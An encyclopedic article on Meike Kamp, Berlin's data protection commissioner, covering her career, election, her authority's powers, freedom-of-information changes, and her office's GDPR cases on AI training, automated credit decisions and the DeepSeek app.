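# Meike Kamp, Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information: career, office and work on AI

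## Career before the office and election in 2022

Meike Kamp is a German lawyer who has been the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information since November 2022. Her office, the Berlin authority for short (BlnBDI in German), checks how the city-state's public bodies and the companies based there handle information about people. It also oversees freedom of information, the public's right to see official files. Berlin's state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, elects the commissioner. When it elected Kamp, she had already spent fourteen years in two state data protection authorities. The AI questions she later dealt with arose under the same data protection law, which governs who may use data about people, for what purpose, and on what legal ground.

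### The law and its supervisors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law on handling personal data, in force since 2018. Companies and public agencies need a legal ground to collect, store or pass on such data, such as the person's consent, a contract with them or a statutory duty. People have the right to know what data an organisation holds about them and, under certain conditions, to have it corrected or deleted. A separate EU directive from 2016 covers police work on criminal offences, and Germany had to write it into federal and state law.

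Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Most disputes are about what "identifiable" means. The GDPR covers a customer number or a device's internet address only as long as someone can trace it to a person. A small change to the definition can therefore remove large amounts of data from the law's scope. When the European Commission proposed such a change, Kamp publicly objected that it touched the core of data protection, according to BlnBDI's press release for European Data Protection Day, *Meike Kamp zum Europäischen Datenschutztag* (2026).

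Germany has no single data protection authority. Its states run most of the public administration, and data protection developed state by state. Berlin's first commissioner, Hans-Joachim Kerkau, took office on 1 November 1979, according to the anniversary volume *25 Jahre Datenschutz in Berlin* (2008); the office began supervising private companies only in 1995. The GDPR lets each member state decide how many authorities to have. In Germany, the federal and state legislatures settled this in the Federal Data Protection Act and the states' own acts, according to the Berlin authority's proposed amendments, *Vorschläge zur Änderung des Berliner Datenschutzgesetzes (BlnDSG)* (2026). Broadly, the federal commissioner supervises federal bodies, and each state authority supervises its state's public bodies and the private companies established there. Firms in Berlin and Hamburg therefore have different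 supervisors under the same regulation.

Germany has 18 data protection authorities, according to MLex's *Berlin data protection authority gets new boss after one-year wait* (2022). The federation and fifteen of the sixteen states have one each, while Bavaria has one for the public sector and another for companies. The independent authorities meet in the Data Protection Conference to coordinate how they interpret the law. Kamp held its yearly chair in 2025, as BlnBDI's *Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte übernimmt Vorsitz der Datenschutzkonferenz 2025* (2025) announced.

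The commissioner needs independence because she has to examine the government of the state that pays for her office. The Berlin Data Protection Act of June 2018, published in the state's law gazette (Senatsverwaltung für Justiz, Verbraucherschutz und Antidiskriminierung, *Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin*, 2018), therefore makes her a supreme state authority, with no ministry above her. She may not seek or accept instructions. The state audit office can inspect her accounts, but only to the extent that this does not impair her independence.

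### From credit scores to the Bundesrat

Little is on record about Kamp's training. *Meike Kamp*, a speaker profile from the conference organiser Medientage, and *Meike Kamp is Berlin's new data protection commissioner* (2022), from the news agency dpa, both call her a lawyer, but neither names a university or an examination. A commissioner must have learned data protection law in professional practice. She must also be qualified either for judicial office, which in Germany takes two state law examinations, or for the senior administrative service, so Kamp must hold one of these two qualifications.

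Her documented career begins in 2005 at the Independent Centre for Data Protection in Schleswig-Holstein, the German state's data protection authority. She worked there until 2010 and led the unit for data protection in the private sector, online services and telecommunications. The best evidence of her work there is a long study on credit scoring, which she and Thilo Weichert, then head of the centre, wrote for the federal consumer ministry between May and November 2005.

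A credit score is a numerical estimate of how likely a person is to repay a loan. The lender, or a specialised firm such as Schufa, Germany's best-known credit bureau, derives statistical patterns from the records of many past borrowers. It then applies the resulting formula to the applicant's details, and the lender uses the score to decide on the loan or its price. In *Scoringsysteme zur Beurteilung der Kreditwürdigkeit*, Kamp and Weichert (2005) assessed each step separately because the general patterns may be anonymous, while the applicant's score is clearly personal data, and the law treats the two differently. Training a model on many people's data and then applying it to one person involves much the same steps, so the study is a fair introduction to the legal problems that AI later posed for Kamp.

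Kamp and Weichert first wanted to know what lenders did in practice. Published literature left large gaps, so they sent questionnaires to some 500 credit institutions, of which 29 replied. They took the low response to mean that the banks either thought the subject unimportant or did not want to talk about it. With a response rate under six per cent, the survey cannot show how common any practice was, and they used it only to illustrate the variety of systems in use. They also drew on interviews, the centre's inspections, and a workshop in Hamburg with lenders, scoring firms, supervisors and consumer representatives.

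Their main objection was not that the scores lacked a statistical basis. Many of the characteristics that went into a score, demographic ones in particular, did correlate with repayment across a large group. But a correlation in the group says little about an individual who departs from it, and some characteristics could discriminate. Kamp and Weichert concluded that general statutory permissions usually could not justify credit scoring; a lender needed the customer's consent or an express basis in the loan contract. Each characteristic had to bear directly on creditworthiness and must not discriminate. Outside scoring firms faced further conditions, since they had no dealings with the customer at all. And where a score settled the matter, lenders ran into the ban on automated decisions in section 6a of the Federal Data Protection Act as it then stood. (The corresponding rule today is Article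 22 of the GDPR.)

According to the study, lenders also owed customers, free of charge, their score, the data behind it and the weight of the main factors, but mostly did not comply. The study found that existing law struck a reasonable balance, apart from a few gaps such as the lack of a penalty for refusing to give customers this information, but was badly under-enforced. It recommended better practice in the industry, more advice from consumer organisations and stricter inspection by the data protection authorities. Firms that had left over 470 questionnaires unanswered might not have improved their practice unprompted. The study was one of two reports for the ministry that brought scoring to wide public notice, and in June 2006 the consumer minister, Horst Seehofer, called for more transparency in credit checks. The Bundestag later added a specific provision on scoring to the federal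 act, with effect from April 2010.

Because supervision was divided, as described above, Schleswig-Holstein had no jurisdiction over many of the companies whose methods the study covered. Kamp and Weichert therefore described named firms separately from the legal analysis, which they wrote in abstract terms without attributing violations to anyone. Their conclusions bound only the centre, in its own later inspections.

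In 2010 Kamp moved to the Berlin authority, where she stayed for nine years. According to Medientage, she worked there on data protection, media and freedom of information. By the end she was head of the legal unit responsible for business. The GDPR took effect in her last full year there, bringing much higher fines for companies and new duties for the authorities that supervise them. She therefore already knew the authority, especially its work with companies, when she returned as commissioner.

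In between, she represented the state of Bremen in the Bundesrat's committees for legal and internal affairs. The Bundesrat is the chamber through which the state governments take part in federal legislation. Its committees review bills before the full chamber votes, and officials often sit in them for their ministers. Her work there concerned the drafting of federal law in general, including police and security law, from a government's perspective, more than the application of data protection law. It is the only part of her documented career outside a supervisory authority.

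### A vacancy of one year

Kamp's predecessor, Maja Smoltczyk, left in October 2021, and nobody succeeded her for a year. Volker Brozio led the authority on an acting basis after she left. Parliament had elected Smoltczyk in January 2016, and her five-year term ended in January 2021. By statute, a commissioner whose term has ended stays on at the request of the parliament's presidium until a successor takes office, but for no more than nine months, a limit Smoltczyk reached in October.

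The only explanation on record for the delay comes from MLex, which reported on the day of the vote that the state government had been unable to agree on a candidate. It did not name the people under discussion or the point in dispute. The election of a new parliament in September 2021 probably added to the delay, because the coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the Left took office only that December. But this accounts for two or three months of the vacancy, not the other nine. Parliament makes the choice and the government has no formal say in it, but in practice a candidate needs the governing parties' votes, so a quarrel among them is enough to leave the post empty.

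On 27 September 2022 the president of the Abgeordnetenhaus, Dennis Buchner, put the election on the agenda with a one-page paper, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wahl der oder des Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (2022), which set out the legal requirements and named no candidate. The vote took place on 6 October. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Plenarprotokoll* (2022), the verbatim record of the sitting, shows that Buchner greeted Smoltczyk and Kamp in the gallery and announced that the coalition groups were proposing Kamp. The liberal FDP, then in opposition, had asked for a secret ballot. Nobody spoke for or against Kamp.

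Under Berlin's constitution a candidate for this office needs a majority of all members of parliament, whether or not they take part. An abstention or an empty seat therefore hurts as much as a vote against. The house had 147 members at the time, which put the threshold at 74. The count came to 123 valid ballots:

| Vote | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Yes | 94 |
| No | 7 |
| Abstention | 22 |

Kamp, who was 47, received twenty more votes than she needed, and dpa was right to speak of a broad majority. The three governing parties held 92 seats, so at least two of her votes came from the opposition. More may have, since 24 members cast no ballot and the vote was secret. The coalition had been divided for a year before it proposed her, but few members voted against her.

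Buchner appointed her on 15 November 2022. Two months later, in a Q&A with the trade publication Global Data Review, she discussed the planned successor to the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States that the EU's Court of Justice had struck down in 2020. She also discussed how to settle the questions of interpretation that the GDPR still left open, which matters in Germany because 18 authorities interpret the regulation.

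### How long the term runs

The Berlin Data Protection Act protects the commissioner from the politicians who elect her by allowing her removal against her will during her term only for serious misconduct or because she no longer meets the conditions for the office. It also bars her from holding another salaried post, practising a profession on the side, sitting on a company's supervisory board, belonging to a government or parliament, or giving paid expert opinions outside court.

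The term lasts five years, and parliament may re-elect a commissioner once. Counted from her appointment, Kamp's first term ends in mid-November 2027. A second full term would take her to November 2032. If the parties again fail to agree in time, the presidium can ask her to stay for up to nine months, until August 2028. The post would then become vacant, as it did in 2021. The parliament elected in September 2026 will make the decision, and its majority may differ from the one that chose her.

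## What the Berlin authority does and who supervises AI

The Berlin commissioner's office, which parliament has to fill again in 2027, has no separate remit for AI. When a company or agency trains or runs an AI system on personal data, the GDPR applies as it does to any other software, and the Berlin authority can investigate. The EU's 2024 AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, requires its own supervisors, and Kamp has argued that data protection authorities should be among them.

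The courts are exempt from Kamp's supervision in their judicial work, and so is the state audit office in its independent work. Kamp wants to delete the audit office's exemption because, as BlnBDI argued in its proposals for amending the Berlin act, the GDPR allows one only for courts. Journalism, research, art and literature are exempt too. BlnBDI's annual report for 2025, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, describes a man's complaint that German Wikipedia showed a photo of his house, with the address, in a list of protected monuments. Kamp's office declined the case, and the Berlin administrative court agreed, reasoning that a structured list with explanations and references is a reference work and so counts as literature. He could still sue in the civil courts.

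### From advice to fine

An information and complaints desk receives submissions from the public. Its staff answer simple questions themselves, often with standard texts, for example on how to request a copy of one's data from a company. If a complaint points to a breach, they check the evidence and ask for missing documents before passing the file to the responsible department.

The department begins by asking the company what it does with the data. If the company does not answer, the authority can formally order it to provide the information and then impose a coercive payment. A book publisher that had rented out customers' addresses for advertising refused to say how many, and the authority threatened it with a payment of 500 euros. The publisher sued and lost in October 2025, when the administrative court held that the authority may demand information even without suspecting a breach,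 and that a company, unlike a person, cannot refuse in order to avoid incriminating itself. The publisher has applied for leave to appeal.

Once the facts are clear, the authority can warn a company that a planned use of data would probably break the law, or reprimand it for a breach that has already happened. Reprimands carry no fine, but companies do challenge them in court. The operator of Berlin's S-Bahn trains received one for refusing to give a passenger the video footage of himself. It sued, arguing that the footage was not personal data because the operator could not tell who was in it. In May 2025 the higher administrative court rejected that argument because the purpose of the recordings was to let the police identify people when necessary. It still cancelled the reprimand, because it found that the operator could not reasonably be expected to search its recordings for one passenger,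 whose interest in the footage it thought slight. The passenger has taken the case to the Federal Administrative Court.

An order goes further than a reprimand and can, for example, require a company to delete data. The last step is a fine. When the authority fined the operator of a poorly secured mailbox containing health data, it counted the sensitivity of the data against the operator. It counted the immediate change of passwords, the cooperation and the length of the proceedings in the operator's favour. A company can also settle by admitting the breach, and in return the authority may shorten the proceedings and reduce the fine. A working group led by Berlin wrote the German authorities' leaflet on such settlements, published in December 2025.

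The authority has much weaker powers over public bodies. It can give most of them binding orders, but it cannot enforce these with coercive payments, and it cannot fine them. These limits also protect state-owned companies that perform public tasks, which Kamp considers unjustified because private firms doing comparable work have no such protection. The fines of 2025 included some for unauthorised searches in POLIKS, the Berlin police database, but these must have gone to individuals, since the authority cannot fine the police as a body. Kamp has proposed coercive payments of up to 50,000 euros against public bodies, modelled on Germany's financial supervision law.

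| Measure | Private companies | Most public bodies | Police and justice work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal criticism | Reprimand | Reprimand | Objection |
| Binding order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coercive payment | Yes | No | No |
| Fine | Yes | No | No |

### The gap over police and justice

The work of police and prosecutors on criminal offences falls under the EU directive of 2016, not the GDPR. In this area, section 13(2) of the Berlin Data Protection Act allows the commissioner only to issue an objection. She tells the body concerned what it has done wrong and sets a deadline for a reply, which should also describe what the body has done about it. If the body carries on, she cannot stop it. According to a paper published by the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, an objection is not a binding instruction and has no direct legal effect; at most it leads to a review.

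Kamp considers this a breach of EU law. Article 47(2) of the directive requires member states to give supervisors effective corrective powers, and she wants the same powers that the GDPR provides. The police could still challenge any order in court, including by urgent application. The European Commission shares her reading and has opened infringement proceedings against Germany over the same shortcoming, though opening proceedings is not a court judgment.

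Kamp also makes a practical argument, which may be the better one. When legislators give the police new and intrusive powers, they often add regular inspections by the data protection authority as a safeguard to make up for the intrusion. But inspections are a weak safeguard if the authority cannot order the police to end a measure it finds unlawful.

The Senate's interior department left most of her proposals, including this one, out of its bill to amend the Data Protection Act. Parliament passed the amending law in spring 2026. The department explained the changes in a circular to Berlin's public bodies, Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport's *Rundschreiben SenInnSport I Nr. 4/2026* (2026). The only changes it lists under the heading of the 2016 directive are relaxed formalities for contracts with data processors and for the registers in which agencies record their processing. The Senate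 and the parliamentary majority have in effect turned her down on the police by leaving the rules unchanged. However, the commissioner gained a secure legal basis for acting on the federal rules that cover cookies and other access to people's devices.

### A record year

The authority was contacted by 9,224 people in 2025, about 50% more than in the previous year and the most in any year since the GDPR took effect.

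| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 4,171 | 6,368 |
| Formal complaints | 1,865 | 2,856 |
| Reported data breaches | 1,262 | 1,462 |

Banks, debt collectors and companies that force customers to use an app accounted for much of the growth. BlnBDI also named AI chatbots as a considerable cause. People ask a chatbot who can help with a data protection problem, and it refers them to the authority. They increasingly have it write the complaint as well. Some of these complaints cited court rulings and legal literature that do not exist, and the chatbots' predictions of success often raised false hopes. The authority expects longer processing times and is looking into AI tools for its own work.

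The number of sanctions was small by comparison. The authority issued one warning, 53 reprimands and no orders, along with 13 notices of coercive payments. It imposed 59 fines in 18 decisions, totalling 79,450 euros, and not all of them were final by the end of the year. The average fine was about 1,350 euros, so most of them probably went to individuals or small businesses. The absence of orders is slightly at odds with Kamp's demand for the power to give them to the police, since she gave none in 2025 where she already had that power. But the power to give orders can have an effect without being used if those subject to it know it exists.

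The staff has grown considerably in recent years, and in summer 2026 Kamp was adding a level of management between the department heads and the caseworkers. BlnBDI's job notice *Starke Führungstalente für eine starke Behörde gesucht* (2026) advertised for the head of a future finance unit in Department III, which deals with law. The head leads up to ten people, distributes incoming cases, signs off decisions and personally handles debt collection. The unit covers one of the fields in which complaints had risen most.

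### Access to official files

Berlin has had a freedom of information act since 1999, and anyone whose request for files is unsuccessful can turn to Kamp. In 2025, 91 people did. She relies largely on persuasion in these cases. One man asked the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, for the questions and answers from a past medical exam. The hospital refused because it planned to reuse the questions, and it kept refusing after Kamp's office told it that the law contained no such exception. Another man asked the finance department for a list of its data-processing contracts with a tax office in Brandenburg. The department refused, saying that the act did not cover the other office. About three months after he objected, it turned out that there were no such contracts.

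The governing coalition had promised to develop the act into a transparency law, under which authorities publish information without waiting for a request, but its bill would restrict access instead. In BlnBDI's *Beauftragte kritisiert geplante Änderungen an Informationsfreiheit und Datenschutzgesetz* (2026), a press release from 9 March, Kamp said that Berlin would fall back among the lowest-ranked German states. In her view, the existing exceptions already protected critical infrastructure and tax secrets. She objected in particular to an exception for files that might matter in a legal dispute, because a dispute is practically always possible in administrative work. She said it would be "the end of freedom of information" if the effort of disclosure alone decided whether whole branches of government stayed closed.

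The law passed anyway. It is dated 1 April 2026 and took effect on 16 April. The act no longer covers any information about critical infrastructure, a change the interior department justified by citing several attacks on Berlin's power supply. Tax administration files are also closed. According to the Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, they contain internal notes and control material from which taxpayers might work out how the tax office checks their returns. Further exceptions cover IT security, professional secrets, plainly abusive requests and information the applicant already has or can easily find elsewhere.

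The final version restricts access less than Kamp had feared in two ways. An earlier draft would have closed any file that an official had marked as confidential, which she thought would invite officials to stamp documents to hide them. The final version requires formal classification under the security clearance act or parliament's own rules. Files on legal claims also stay closed only as long as disclosure threatens the state with direct and concrete harm, and a remote possibility is normally not enough. This is the department's reading in a non-binding circular, and the courts may disagree.

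### The year in the chair

The Data Protection Conference has no permanent office. In March 2025, when Kamp was its chair, it asked the next federal government to create one and to write the conference into the Federal Data Protection Act. At its January meeting, it had set up a permanent working group on AI. Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate lead the group, which also includes the data protection bodies of the churches and public broadcasters. Berlin is helping to write the group's first two papers. One is to explain what organisations must tell people about their use of AI. The other is to turn an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, into concrete measures for reducing the risks of AI models.

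In June the Conference published guidance on technical and organisational measures for AI systems. The guidance lists measures for developers and operators by phase of a system's life, from design to operation. It builds on a method the German authorities already use to translate legal duties into technical ones. The Berlin authority had worked on the guidance since the previous year.

Guidance from October deals with retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that connects a language model to a collection of documents, such as an agency's internal files. The system first compares the meaning of a user's question with the documents. It then gives the closest passages to the language model and instructs it to answer only from these. This reduces invented answers. It also helps with data protection, because an operator can correct or delete a document far more easily than information a model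 has learned in training. And since the model mainly has to word the answer, a smaller one may be enough, which the operator can run on its own computers without sending data to an outside provider.

However, if the developer trained the model unlawfully on personal data, the technique does not fix that. BlnBDI also called the rights of the people whose data are in the model an unsolved problem. Operators therefore still have to assess each use separately. In December, responding to EU plans to amend the GDPR, the Conference asked legislators for specific legal grounds for developing, training and operating AI, and for substitute safeguards where deleting or correcting data in a model would take disproportionate effort.

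### One supervisor or eighteen

Throughout Kamp's year as chair, the Conference also had to defend Germany's system of supervision. Federal politicians were considering moving the supervision of private companies from the states to the federal level. The main argument for the move comes from businesses, particularly those that depend on data, which say that the state authorities interpret the same law differently. A company that operates nationwide would have an interest in a single interpretation, and the GDPR was meant to apply uniformly.

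Kamp acknowledged in her foreword to the annual report that authorities sometimes reach different results, because the facts differ in small but important details or because they read the law differently. But this happens wherever the states carry out federal law, which is the normal arrangement under the constitution. She asked why data protection in particular should be the exception, and suspected that the authorities' independence had something to do with it. She blamed legal uncertainty partly on companies that break the rules first and change course only when a supervisor or a court forces them to. A federal authority would face the same companies and unsettled legal questions.

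She proposes standardisation instead, with common tests that would let the authorities show that they apply the same criteria everywhere. This concedes part of her critics' case, and it will work only if 18 independent authorities reach an agreement and keep to it. A year earlier, in her report for 2024, she had stressed the benefits of proximity. Local firms and associations, she wrote, get individual advice from someone they can reach, and coordination among the states improves the quality of decisions. *Stellungnahme des Senats zum Bericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (Senat von Berlin, 2026) reprints her report alongside the state government's replies. The Senate commented on other parts of the report but not on this passage.

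Kamp is also defending her own institution. Her authority itself took up 2,209 complaints in 2025, of which 2,022 concerned private bodies. Centralisation would take away more than nine tenths of these cases and the only field in which she can impose fines on organisations. She would still supervise the public administration, where her powers are weakest.

### Who supervises the AI Act

The same dispute arises under the AI Act. Each member state has to name market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems meet the legal requirements and can order a system off the market. Article 74(8) limits this choice for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum, border control, the justice system and democratic processes, and for biometric systems used for such purposes. For these systems, a state must choose either its data protection authorities or another authority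 designated under the conditions that the 2016 directive sets for independent supervisors.

In her report for 2024, Kamp took this to mean that the AI Act had already given these fields to the data protection authorities, since in Germany they are also the supervisors under the directive. But a new body with the same guarantees of independence might also satisfy the wording. As a market surveillance authority, Kamp's office would gain binding powers over AI systems used by the police. At present, it can only object to how the police handle data.

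The federal ministries for economic affairs and justice wanted to give the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy and other networks. In October 2024 the states' digital ministers welcomed the plan and asked for the AI Act to be applied in a way that favours innovation and smaller companies. Kamp answered that the act also demands a high level of protection for fundamental rights, and that data protection authorities weigh competing interests every day. She also argued, including to Berlin's governing mayor, that Germany would probably have to amend its constitution if a federal agency were to supervise the AI that state administrations use. The digital ministers had called for the act to be applied uniformly in the state administrations without explaining how to achieve this.

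Kamp and the agency also cooperated. During her year as chair, the Conference and the agency agreed, at Berlin's suggestion, on a procedure for individual cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. But at the end of 2025 she was still writing about plans to centralise enforcement of the EU's digital laws at federal level, and the division of work in December 2026 may differ from what the ministries proposed in 2024. The AI Act leaves the GDPR essentially unchanged, so the Berlin authority remains responsible for the personal data that Berlin's companies and agencies put into AI systems, whichever body checks those systems as products.

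## How AI came onto the agenda: cases against companies

In May 2023, half a year after Kamp took office, the Berlin authority fined a bank 300,000 euros for refusing to explain why its software had rejected a customer's online credit card application. The customer had a high income and a good credit rating, so they doubted the decision and asked for the reasons. According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2023), the bank replied with general information about its scoring process and nothing about the application. The authority said only that the bank was in Berlin, but Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the case as *Deutsche Kreditbank*.

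When software alone makes a decision with serious consequences for someone, the GDPR gives that person extra rights. On request, the company must provide meaningful information about the logic involved (Article 15). The person can also have a human review the decision, and can contest it (Article 22). Customers who do not know what counted against them can hardly contest a decision, because they cannot point to a mistake. When Kamp co-wrote her credit scoring study in 2005, the law had no penalty for withholding such information, but by 2023 it did.

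The fine made up more than half of the 549,410 euros that the authority imposed on private bodies that year, according to a press release from the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2024). It was almost four times the total for 2025. Hamburg's authority later imposed a larger fine for a similar breach. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports a fine of 492,000 euros on a financial company whose software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. It did not matter in either case whether the software was AI, because a fixed list of rules that turns applicants down triggers the same duties as a trained model.

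### The complaint about DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek had no office in the EU, which made it harder for regulators to act against than a Berlin bank. It released its R1 language model in January 2025, and within days its chatbot app led the US download charts. Italy's data protection authority banned the service on 30 January, after the company told it that EU law did not apply. In February several German authorities began a coordinated investigation (Christakis and Raj, *DeepSeek One Year Later*, 2026).

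Kamp's office held that the GDPR applied because DeepSeek offered the app to people in Germany, with a German description in the app stores and a German-language interface. According to DeepSeek, the service collects everything users type, their chat histories, the files they upload, and information about their location, devices and networks. It passes this data to companies in China that process it on DeepSeek's behalf, and stores it on Chinese servers.

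The GDPR allows transfers out of the EU only if the data stay protected at the European level. The simplest basis is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission recognises a country's data protection as sufficient. China has no such decision, so Article 46(1) requires a company sending data there to provide its own safeguards, typically contract clauses, and people must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. In a press release of 27 June 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that it met these requirements. Kamp argued that Chinese authorities have extensive access to the data of Chinese companies, and that users lack the enforceable rights in China that they have in the EU.

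On 6 May the authority had given DeepSeek the choice of meeting the legal conditions for the transfers, stopping them, or removing the app from the German stores itself. The company did none of these. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* pointed out that GDPR breaches normally lead to fines and that a block through the app stores would be new. But it is hard to collect a fine from a company that has no establishment in the EU and does not cooperate.

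Kamp turned instead to the companies that distribute the app. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which must review the report and decide what to do. On 27 June the authority reported the DeepSeek app to the Apple and Google subsidiaries that run the app stores. It had coordinated this with its counterparts in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and informed the Federal Network Agency, which houses Germany's DSA coordinator.

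In August, Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not yet responded, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both eventually refused, and neither company's reasons are on record. In her annual report for 2025, Kamp announced a complaint under Article 20, which requires platforms to reconsider such decisions internally. If that fails, she can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body under Article 21. The body cannot bind the parties, so Apple and Google could still keep the app after both procedures.

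### The wrong article, or the wrong tool?

In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis argues that the authority relied on the wrong provision. Christakis cites guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, under which a transfer occurs only when an organisation subject to the GDPR makes data available to another organisation outside the EU. When someone in Berlin types a question into the app, the data go straight to DeepSeek, with no other organisation sending them. The Board gives this situation as an example in which the transfer rules do not apply. DeepSeek would still need a legal ground for using the data, and would have to inform users properly and keep the data adequately secure, and Christakis would have built the case on those duties.

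He is probably right about the step from the user to DeepSeek. But the authority also objected to DeepSeek passing data to its processors in China, and if those are separate companies, one organisation does hand data to another. Christakis and Raj report that South Korea's authority found DeepSeek had been sending the content of users' prompts to one such company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, and that DeepSeek blocked new transfers in April 2025. The Berlin authority did not name the processors in its press release or annual report, so it is hard to judge from outside how much of its case depends on this second step.

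Christakis also objects to the use of Article 16 because a notice under it is not binding and leaves Apple and Google to decide a difficult legal dispute between an authority and a third company. An app might disappear in one member state and stay available in another without a court having reviewed the dispute. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, he would prefer a formal order under Article 9 of the DSA, which is binding and can be appealed, as a last resort against companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate. DeepSeek comes close to that description. But Article 9 only regulates what such orders must contain, so Kamp would first have to find another law that lets her issue one to app stores.

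The wording of Article 16 weakened her position. A platform that leaves illegal content online after a notice can become liable for it, but only if a careful provider could have recognised that it was illegal without a detailed legal examination. A dispute over Article 46 in which a specialist disagrees with the authority hardly meets that test, so Apple and Google risked little by refusing.

Kamp's office has defended the notice as a pragmatic way to use the EU's digital laws together, but the notice has not worked so far. The app was still in the German stores in January 2026, and Christakis described European enforcement as at an impasse. No outcome of the Article 20 complaint is on record. In South Korea, DeepSeek withdrew its app from the stores in February 2025 at the authority's request and brought it back ten weeks later, after accepting the authority's demands. Christakis and Raj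 attribute this partly to the Korean authority's reputation for tough enforcement. The Berlin complaint covers only the app, not DeepSeek's published models, which organisations can run on their own servers without sending data to China.

### Training on debtors, customers and users

Companies based in Berlin cannot avoid the authority in this way. Its annual report describes what it found when it examined how some of them train AI. The first case began with an inspection at a debt collection company.

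The company used behavioural research and AI to choose the channel, tone and time of day for contacting each debtor. It also fed data about the debtors, their debts and their use of its services into a separate analysis environment, where it trained and improved its models. The privacy notice that debtors received with the first demand for payment did not mention AI training. They could learn of it only from the company's online privacy policy, which was misleading on this point.

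Companies may spread their privacy information over several layers, but the first layer has to contain the purposes of the processing and anything people would not expect. The authority held that debtors had no reason to expect this. They were not the company's customers, and the company had mostly obtained their data from the creditors who hired it.

The company considered its training data anonymous, which would have put the data outside the GDPR. It had cut the link to names, addresses, bank account numbers and certain file numbers, but had kept hash values of names, addresses and birth dates. A hash value is a string of characters computed from an input. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can simply calculate the input from the string. But anyone who already has a list of names and knows the method can compute the hash of each name and look for a match, and a debt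 collector has such a list. The company's measures had made identification more laborious, but the authority's technicians found that it could still re-identify most of the people in this way. It could also do so through business letters that it had to keep by law.

A property platform trained software to sort incoming messages so that customer service could deal with them faster. For the training, it collected a mid-six-figure number of original enquiries from an estimated low five-figure number of people, without telling them. When asked for its legal basis, the platform cited legitimate interests, which allow a company to process data without consent if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

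Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that relies on legitimate interests to tell people which interests it is pursuing when it collects their data. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this duty in a case about a French railway company that made customers state whether they were "Mr" or "Ms". The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection relied on that judgment, and on later decisions by an Austrian court and a Berlin court, to conclude that a company that omits this information cannot use legitimate interests as a legal ground at all. The platform had not told people about the training and had no other legal ground, so the training was unlawful and the authority did not have to weigh any interests. This is a strict result for what looks like an omission in a privacy policy, but people who don't know about the training cannot object to it. A notice sent afterwards would not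 repair the omission for messages the platform had already collected.

The authority was more cautious in the debt collector's case, where it said only that poor information can tip the balance of interests against the company.

The third finding concerns companies that did inform people. Some firms that develop models from their users' data show a banner before training and let anyone opt out without giving a reason. This goes beyond Article 21 of the GDPR, which normally requires people who object to give grounds relating to their own situation. The authority considers that companies may need to offer such an opt-out if they want to train without consent. Some companies suspended their plans, later trained a slightly different model, and treated the earlier objections as void, so users had to object again. The companies argued that the original training had never taken place, so there had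 been nothing to object to.

The authority rejected this because Article 21 lets people object "at any time", which includes the time before processing starts. An objection made in advance blocks later use of the data, as refusing consent would, and in principle still applies if the company changes its plans. There is also a technical reason to allow early objections. Once a language model has been trained on someone's data, the developer may be unable to remove the data without deleting or retraining the model, and copies that others have downloaded stay unchanged. An objection that takes effect only after training may therefore come too late.

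The authority had issued no fines in these cases by the time of the annual report. It had passed the property platform's case to its sanctions unit to consider proceedings and said it would do the same with the debt collector's, in both cases partly because so many people were affected. It reported no such step against the companies that had ignored objections, and it did not name any of the firms. No fine in any of these cases has become public since.

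### Who decides what is personal

The debt collector lost its argument about anonymity because it could still identify people itself. A GDPR change that the European Commission proposed could have made the same argument much stronger for other companies. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. The Commission expects the package to save five billion euros by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

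Under the proposal, information would be personal data for an organisation only if the organisation had means of identifying the person that it was reasonably likely to use. If an organisation without such means passed the information to someone who had them, the information would become personal data only for the recipient. This follows from a draft recital that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March with governments' comments.

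Little would have changed for the debt collector itself, since it holds the names and the letters. But if it had given the hashed records to a separate software firm to train the model, that firm could have argued that the records were not personal data for it, because it had no access to the names. If the argument had succeeded, debtors could not have demanded information from the firm or objected to the training, and the authority could not have intervened against the firm under the GDPR. The collector would still have needed a legal ground for passing the records on. The argument might have failed if the firm could obtain a list of names and compute the hashes itself, unless the collector had added a secret key to the calculation.

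The Commission presented its amendments as clarifying and simplifying the rules while keeping the same level of protection, according to a recital reprinted by the Council of the EU (2026). The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that the Commission also wanted to take account of Court of Justice rulings on pseudonymised data, which can be linked to a person only with additional information. In September 2025 the Court had held that such data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who cannot make the link. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the economics and law blog Truth on the Market, supported the new definition for this reason. It also backed a power for the Commission to specify when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR, so that the authorities enforcing the law would not decide its scope alone.

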